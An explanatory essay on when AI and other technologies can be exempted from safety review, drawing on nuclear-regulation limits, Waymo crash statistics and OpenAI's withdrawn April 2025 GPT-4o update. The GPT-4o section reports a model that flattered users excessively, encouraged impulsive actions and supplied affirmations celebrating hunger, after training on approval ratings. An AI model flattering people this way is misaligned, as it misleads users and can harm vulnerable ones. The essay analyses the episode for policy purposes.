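Experience with earlier models is more informative because researchers can also look for warning signs short of disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such experience as one of several reasons to think that its newer models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The company acknowledges as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, the comparison with earlier models would fail for the model that most needed a full assessment.

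But a rule that covered every imaginable route to catastrophe would exempt nothing, because people can imagine one for almost any software. The EU code partly solves this by requiring developers to describe specific scenarios in which a model could cause systemic harm. A new model can count as similar only if the developer foresees no materially different scenario. Campos thinks that written scenarios also help people disagree productively, because critics can see what a company's safety limits are meant to prevent. Outsiders can challenge a described chain of events more easily than a bare probability, but written scenarios will still miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

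If there is a credible scenario, the cost rule can justify a review even when the probability is very small. But reviewing a smaller model with the same safeguards as one that has already passed might remove almost none of the expected harm, in which case it would be reasonable to skip the review.

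## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: small risks and very many users

A rule triggered by large advances in capability can miss a change in a chatbot's manner. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people so heavily. The danger to a typical user was probably small, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

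### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

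OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaved in practice | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
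| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' impressions. It relied on the numbers, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

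The user trial was a poor way to settle the testers' doubts because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also used approval to train the update, so the trial was likely to share the bias that had caused the problem.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI said its replies flattered users and also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

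OpenAI then changed its review rules. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can now block a launch, even if the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, but it now believed there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

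### Whether an everyday-risk test would have exempted it

An everyday-risk test would probably have exempted the update, whether it compared the risks with those of the previous version of GPT-4o or with those of daily life. The automated tests and the user trial gave little sign of added risk over the previous version, and most people already get insincere praise from friends, colleagues and shop assistants, which seldom does them serious harm. An employee filling in an exemption form in good faith could have described the update as a minor change in tone.

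A stricter test would have required a separate estimate for users already at high risk, such as people in a mental-health crisis. That might have led to a different answer, but none of OpenAI's release tests could have produced the estimate. Testing each change separately would not have helped either, because the problem seems to have come from the combination of changes, as may also have happened with DePuy's hip implant.

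Yet OpenAI did review the update and released it anyway, so abolishing exemptions alone would not have prevented the mistake. Under the cost rule, this review could be worth holding only if the company listened to its testers. The new tests and power to block a launch make review more useful, which strengthens the case for requiring it.

### From one in a million to 800 cases

Suppose, using an invented figure, that an update gives each user an extra one in a million chance of serious harm.

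| People exposed | Expected cases of serious harm |
|---|---|
| 200, as in a small study | 0.0002 |
| 500 million | 500 |
| 800 million | 800 |

An ethics board could reasonably call the study minimal risk, because the chance that it will seriously harm anyone is only about 1 in 5,000. But giving the update to 800 million people is like running four million of these studies at once, and no board has ever had to consider that many together.

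The harm would also be almost impossible to detect by counting cases. Suppose 100 in every million users would suffer the same kind of harm during a trial without the update, and 101 would with it. A trial would need about 1.6 billion people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it was visible in ordinary conversations. If an update caused 800 extra cases of self-harm worldwide but the model's replies didn't sound odd, the company might never find out.

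Testing the replies is much more practical. If an update raised the share of dangerous replies in staged crisis conversations from 10 to 15 per cent, about 700 conversations with each version would usually be enough to detect the increase. Nobody could convert it precisely into a number of injured people, but a reviewer would still have good reason to stop the release.

### What is known about harm to users

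Some replies from the withdrawn version were alarming. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them, including one about "the clean burn of hunger". Nobody was hurt, but a person who really had an eating disorder could have received the same reply.

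Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the April update in light of a later New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people who spiralled after asking a chatbot questions. Such cases justify investigation and show the kind of harm a release test should look for. But they are weak evidence about how often flattery causes harm, because journalists hear about the worst outcomes and cannot observe what would have happened to those people without the chatbot.

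OpenAI's October figures suggest how many users may be vulnerable. The company estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15 per cent, partly overlapping with these groups, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Raicu noted in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. At that scale, the first two shares amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

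These figures measure how common distress is among users, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused it. In a population that large, many people will be in crisis in any week, and some will turn to a chatbot for that reason. The figures also date from six months after OpenAI withdrew the update. They are rough, too, because when a condition is rare, even a good detector can wrongly flag more people than it correctly identifies. If 3 in 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector found all of them but wrongly flagged another 4 in 10,000, it would report 0.07 per cent.

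The figures are more useful for judging how unevenly a risk might be spread among users. If all 800 cases in the earlier example were among the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, the risk to each of them would be 1 in 1,500 rather than 1 in a million.

There is better evidence that versions of a model differ in how they respond to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared replies for OpenAI found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about severe mental-health symptoms, and 52 per cent fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. In automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the GPT-5 released in August. An update can therefore greatly change how a chatbot handles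 a crisis, even when the model's name stays the same.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, using conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and measured replies instead of what happened to users. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which is enough to detect large differences between versions but leaves considerable doubt about small ones.

### A nuclear exemption with two limits

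The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once tried to write an exemption that took account of both the risk to each person and the total risk. On 3 July 1990, it published its "below regulatory concern" policy (Federal Register, 1990), a framework for deciding when slightly radioactive products, waste and land no longer needed some or all of the NRC's controls.

The commission used an everyday-risk test to set the limit for individuals. It noted that people in Denver receive 60 to 70 millirem (thousandths of a rem, a unit of radiation dose) more natural radiation a year than people in Washington, D.C., and that a return flight across the country adds about 5 millirem. Since hardly anyone chooses a home or a flight because of such differences, the commission concluded that people commonly accept differences of 5 to 10 millirem. It set the limit at an average of 10 millirem a year for the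 most exposed group. For consumer products and other widely distributed materials, it chose an interim limit of 1 millirem because one person might use several of them.

The limit for the whole population was 1,000 person-rem a year, where person-rem are the doses of everyone exposed, added together. The commission assumed that each rem carries a 5 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer, however thinly the dose is spread. The two limits therefore work out as follows:

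- 1 millirem a year: 0.001 × 0.0005 = a 1 in 2 million yearly risk for each person
- 1,000 person-rem a year: 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 expected deaths a year in total

A consumer product that gave each exposed person 1 millirem would reach the limit on total dose at a million people. Beyond that number, the permitted dose per person would have to fall as the product became more popular. For a chatbot with 800 million users, a limit of half a death a year would allow each user a yearly risk of death of only 1 in 1.6 billion.

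Both limits are necessary. If a companion app with 5,000 users gave each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the expected toll would be half a death. The total limit would exempt the app, so only the individual limit would protect its users.

In the policy, the commission also said it would define each activity broadly and would not let companies dilute or divide radioactive material to escape its controls. An AI regulator could similarly treat a year's updates to one chatbot as a single activity, so that a developer could not stay below the limit by releasing them separately.

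But another provision undermined the total limit. Companies could leave out anyone who received less than 0.1 millirem a year, which corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in 20 million. If 250 million people each received just under that amount, the true total would be almost 25,000 person-rem, with about 12 expected deaths a year, yet a company could report zero. The commission thought that including such tiny doses would complicate the calculations and give a false impression of certainty. That is a reasonable worry about the estimates, but the provision excludes tiny doses to very many people, which a total limit is meant to catch.

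The commissioners also disagreed about the size of the total limit. Commissioner Curtiss wanted 100 person-rem and pointed out that 15 exempt activities near the higher limit would cause 5 to 10 additional health effects a year. A critique hosted by the Federation of American Scientists said that the NRC had decided not to regulate activities that might kill one person every two years.

Congress ended the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, before the commission had much experience with it. Under the Act, the 1990 statement and an earlier one from 1986 on exempting radioactive waste "shall have no effect". The Act gives no reasons, but the same section protects the right of states to regulate the disposal of waste that the NRC exempts, which suggests that a dispute over state authority was at least part of the explanation. Curtiss had also objected to the policy for this reason, arguing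 that if the commission considered a risk too small to regulate, it had little basis for forbidding a state to regulate it. The repeal is therefore poor evidence that combining the two limits was a mistake.

The idea of a lower threshold returned after a 2025 presidential order to reform the NRC, when some experts called for a scientifically justified "below regulatory concern" level, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed dropping its requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" while retaining its dose limits. But the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the draft keeps the assumption that no dose is entirely safe. Under that assumption, very small doses to very many people still add up to expected deaths.

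### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC's safety goals for nuclear power plants, also from 1986, are a separate policy. An NRC staff paper restates their two numerical objectives:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

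The exact wording matters to anyone who wants to copy the goals. The goals compare accidents with accidents and cancers with cancers, and they concern people near a plant, not the whole country. They are objectives rather than legal limits, since the policy statement "was not a regulation".

The goals limit added risk to 0.1 per cent of everyday risk. Suppose other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year. An ordinary everyday-risk test would let a product add the same risk again, or 400,000 deaths a year among 800 million users. The 0.1 per cent limit would allow only 1 in 2 million a year, so a chatbot that added a 1 in a million yearly risk of accidental death would fail.

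This is much safer, but it still does not limit total deaths. At 1 in 2 million, 800 million users would have an expected 400 deaths a year, and twice as many users would have twice as many deaths. The second goal refers to a population, but it limits a percentage rather than total deaths. If 2 in 1,000 people near a plant die of cancer each year, the goal permits an expected 0.02 additional deaths a year among 10,000 neighbours and 2 among a million.

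An earlier proposal came closer to counting deaths. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the goals to a trial version that the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards produced in 1980, with separate limits for individuals and for society. The committee aimed for fewer than two delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year, and considered ten unacceptable. It also gave extra weight to rare accidents that would kill many people at once. For comparison, it cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant generating the same amount of electricity would kill 10 to 200 people.

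A similar limit for chatbots might be set as a number of serious harms per billion conversations. It would not penalise a product for being popular, because the permitted harm would rise with use. For the same reason, a regulator could not use it to tell when a product had become so widely used that even a small improvement in safety would justify an expensive review.

### Whether every popular product would need review

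A total limit may seem to rule out exemptions for anything widely used. No developer could show that an update's risk was below 1 in 1.6 billion, so even a corrected spelling mistake might need full safety review. The NRC faced this problem with products it had already exempted. Its chairman, Carr, listed their estimated doses in his reply to Curtiss.

| Exempt product | Total dose (person-rem a year) | Expected deaths a year | Within 1,000? | Within 100? |
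|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke detectors | 800 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| Watches with luminous tritium paint | 1,200 | 0.6 | No | No |
| Gas lantern mantles containing thorium | 8,600 | 4.3 | No | No |

Smoke detectors are the best example for critics of total limits. Their radiation might kill someone every two or three years, but they are installed to save people from fires. Under a rule that counted only the radiation, putting a detector in every home would count as worse than putting one in every tenth home.

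Curtiss answered that, under the policy, the commission could still exempt a product above the total limit if an analysis showed that its total dose was as low as reasonably achievable. Smoke detectors would need that analysis once, rather than for every detector sold, and if they passed, the whole category could be exempt.

The same approach would work for many software changes. A regulator could exempt spelling corrections as a category, because nobody can describe a plausible way for them to cause serious harm. Changes to a chatbot's personality, its memory or the rewards used in its training would not qualify, since OpenAI suspects that all three contributed to the problems with the April 2025 update.

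A review of a popular product also costs little per user. If a review cost $1 million and prevented only 1 per cent of the 800 cases in the earlier example, it would cost about an eighth of a cent per user and $125,000 for each serious harm prevented. The 1980 proposal for nuclear plants allowed for spending up to $1 million to avert one delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert one early death.

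A more serious objection is that review delays improvements. The GPT-5 update that OpenAI described in October 2025 reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by an estimated 65 to 80 per cent. Suppose an old version causes 800 serious harms a year and a new one would halve that number. Each week spent reviewing the new version would then allow about eight more serious harms. A regulator that counts the total harm from releasing updates too early should also count the harm from releasing improvements too late. It should review safety fixes faster than changes meant to make the product more pleasant to use.

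## Driverless cars: comparison with the everyday risk of human driving

Driverless cars have the best everyday comparison of any AI system now in wide use, because police record crashes, governments estimate how far people drive, and almost everyone is exposed to the danger of driving. A regulator has no firm figure to compare with a chatbot's risk, since nobody counts the harm that ordinary conversations do. Driverless cars are therefore the fairest case for judging the everyday-risk test.

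### Counting crashes per mile

The basic comparison divides one crash rate by another:

difference = (driverless crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile) − 1.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo counts crashes that were the other driver's fault and injuries to anyone inside or outside its cars.

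The human crash rate is hard to estimate because people often don't report minor collisions, or even some injuries. Federal rules, by contrast, at first required companies to report any physical contact, and in 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes no vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mile per hour. Waymo raises the human rate using a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 per cent.

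A fair comparison also measures human driving in crashed vehicles per mile, because a robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so using crashes per mile for human drivers would make an equally safe fleet look more than 70 per cent worse.

The comparison also depends on location. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A car with Waymo's overall rate would have 66 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than Phoenix drivers and 90 per cent fewer than San Francisco drivers. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison, and it can't adjust for the time of day because the public data on human mileage are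 yearly averages.

### What outsiders found

Waymo produces this analysis itself, although journals have reviewed its methods and anyone can download the data. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless technology and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes in that group with police-reported crashes of human drivers from 2021 to 2024, again excluding freeways.

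| Analysis | Type of crash | All locations | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Any injury | 82% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 94% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reportable | 68% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any injury | 81% fewer | 76% fewer |

In both analyses, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the estimates of San Francisco's human crash rate differ widely. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate. They used the whole urban area and made no allowance for unreported crashes, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its taxis work. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 to about 1.9, so most of the gap must come from other choices, probably the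 weighting by location. Dense streets are more dangerous, and ignoring that would be unfair to Waymo. But even against a human rate of 1.9, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 64 per cent lower.

The outside check is not completely independent, because it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. It also does not cover other companies' crash rates, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. A rule that exempted "driverless cars" based on this record would extend Waymo's result to competitors whose crash rates outsiders cannot check.

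Empty cars also complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from several companies and found that 28 per cent of crashes of driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44 per cent for driverless cars with people inside. Jang concluded that occupancy explained about 42 per cent of the gap in severity.

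That doesn't cancel the benefit. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. Putting fewer people in danger is a real advantage, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

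### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its figures imply that its cars had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, when human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is accurate, three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes, but it doesn't show how many of the three were fatal.

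In 2016, two RAND Corporation researchers, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to settle the matter. Let F be the human death rate per mile and C the level of confidence required. If a driverless car were exactly as deadly as a human driver, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ. The required distance is the one at which that chance falls to 1 − C:

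n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and if two occurred, to about 578 million. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

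A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo had already driven over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026), so it added at most about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in around 16 months. But it can drive that far only because it already sells rides to the public. If regulators required this proof before allowing a commercial service, no company could realistically supply it.

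The proof may also come from software that is no longer in use. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions because each has driven too few miles to assess separately. This is sensible for measuring the programme's overall effect, but a regulator can't assume that the latest version is as safe as the average of the earlier ones.

The local human drivers whom Teoh and colleagues studied had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, we would expect about one fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have a one in three chance of driving that far without one.

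At the same rate, human drivers would have roughly six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If none of Waymo's three most serious crashes was fatal, that would be good evidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. If all three were fatal, the evidence would be weaker, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer fatal crashes.

Injury rates can be tested sooner than death rates. At the 2013 US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. But using injuries to predict deaths assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries stays the same, and a good injury record on slow streets may not predict the death rate on fast roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in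 the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8 per cent of the human crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24 per cent).

### Which human drivers should count

Average human driving includes drunk, tired and distracted driving. Using it as the benchmark lets a company impose more danger the worse people drive, which is the same flaw that a relative standard has in research on children. Waymo defends the benchmark on the grounds that it measures the effect of replacing existing traffic. Teoh and colleagues also consider the comparison legitimate, but warn that a driverless car is not "safe" just because it crashes less often than human drivers do.

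Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, estimated how much difference a stricter benchmark would make. He used a study that recorded more than 3,500 people driving their own cars, so it captured small bumps as well as serious crashes. Drivers averaged 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles. The rate was 2,010 for sober driving but 1,350 for attentive driving. A driver who was sober, rested, attentive and cautious would have 1,347, or 33 per cent fewer than average.

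Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, though it did not necessarily cause them all. A regulator who chose sober drivers as the reference population might therefore cut the limit on deaths by up to two-fifths, but would barely change the limit on minor crashes.

The table shows how stricter benchmarks would affect the evidence problem, assuming for illustration that deaths fall in the same proportion as crashes. The survey figures come from research in Tianjin, China, that Goodall reviewed.

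| Yardstick | Crashes compared with the average driver | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Same | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver | 33% fewer | 0.73 | 410 million |
| Driver with a child in the back seat | 67% fewer | 0.36 | 825 million |
| "Tolerable" risk in the survey | 80% fewer | 0.22 | 1.4 billion |
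| "Broadly acceptable" risk in the survey | 99% fewer | 0.011 | 27 billion |

Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would satisfy every yardstick except the last. The IIHS figure of 35 per cent for police-reportable crashes in San Francisco would only just satisfy the second. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the choice of comparison drivers can decide the result when the safety advantage is modest. In any case, the survey is a weak basis for a legal limit because it gave respondents US crash rates that were about a quarter of the true figures, which may have influenced their answers.

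Companies can also compare a car with an ideal driver in simulation. Waymo (2022) modelled a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger, and acknowledged that no such person exists. In simulated crashes, this driver prevented 62 per cent of collisions and Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent, according to The Robot Report. Companies can run such a test before a car carries passengers. But Waymo designed the model driver, and the simulations can include only situations that somebody has thought to reconstruct.

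British law sets a stricter standard for driverless cars than matching the average human driver. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. The principles take effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve them.

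The Department for Transport's draft *Automated vehicles*, published in June 2026, proposes requiring driverless cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, without requiring them to be safer. It explains that these drivers are better than average because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this standard too low for machines that never get tired, while companies objected that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

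The draft attaches no crash rate to the phrase. Officials would judge a car's behaviour, including how it controls its speed and position, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, deals with other road users and adapts to conditions. This largely avoids the evidence problem, because an examiner can observe behaviour without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. However, it assumes that cars that behave carefully will make the roads safer. The Department for Transport expects this, but a car could pass every planned test and still fail in a situation the tests did not include. The government would therefore also assess the fleet's performance every year.

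### Good averages and new failures

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

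Waymo's 82 per cent figure excludes freeways, so it was no evidence against the DMV's finding. Because the figure is an average, it could hide a similar problem on the roads it does cover. If a new software fault had caused 20 more injury crashes during the 271 million miles, the reduction would have been 80 per cent instead of 82. Few readers would have noticed the fault from that figure, even if all 20 crashes had happened in the same way and a simple repair could have prevented them.

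A software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once and recur until somebody corrects the code. Human drivers also make mistakes at construction sites, but they don't all start making the same one overnight. A software update can also fix every car quickly, which isn't possible with human drivers. Regulators therefore have good reason to investigate a repeated failure before it has caused enough injuries to change the average injury rate.

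Crash rates barely reflect some failures. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, owned by General Motors. The Cruise car then dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. In a table of crash rates, this would appear as one injury crash started by a human driver. Yet a person driving the Cruise car would probably have realised that someone was under it. The incident helped to end Cruise's driverless programme.

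Averages can also hide who bears the risk. Goodall gives the example of a driverless car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians face more danger and gain nothing in return. Waymo's own data are reassuring here, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists. The earlier IIHS data were less clear for cyclists. Waymo's rate was 19 per cent higher than human drivers', but this figure is based on only three crashes and is consistent with anything from a 62 per cent reduction to a rate more than three times as high.

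Regulators could overreact to failures by driverless cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state highway safety offices complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo estimates that its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles, so stopping the whole service for three months could cause around 150 more injury crashes if average human drivers covered the same distance. California's restriction was much narrower. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, it applied where the failures had occurred, left city streets open, and will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

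### Vehicle exemptions and staged permits

Neither the main US federal vehicle exemption nor California's permits set a maximum crash rate based on human drivers. The federal exemption concerns a vehicle's equipment. Manufacturers normally have to meet detailed safety standards, which can be awkward for a car designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal law lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) grant temporary exemptions on several grounds, including that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards. That test compares the vehicle with other vehicles rather than with human drivers, and an exemption does not establish that the software drives well.

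Goodall explains that NHTSA must order a manufacturer to remedy a defect that creates an "unreasonable risk", even if the vehicle complies with every safety standard. A company may therefore have to recall cars with an excellent average safety record. In 2021 he found no state or federal rule that set a maximum crash, injury or death rate for driverless cars.

California controls how the cars are used through separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. The November order restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Such permits divide the review into stages rather than exempting a company from it, so that the company can gather evidence while the regulator limits how many people are exposed.

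Human crash rates could help a regulator decide how large each stage should be. If a new company's cars might, at worst, be ten times as deadly as human drivers, then at that rate a first stage of 4 million miles would cause about 0.4 deaths on average. If nobody was injured in that stage, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers do. Letting the company drive 275 million miles at once would risk about 30 deaths if nobody intervened.

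A move to freeways would need a new stage, because miles driven on city streets are weak evidence of how the cars would perform at 65 miles per hour. The company would also have to report its mileage by location, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, and by type of road. Without those figures, a regulator could not tell from the number of crashes whether the cars were safer than the human drivers they replaced.
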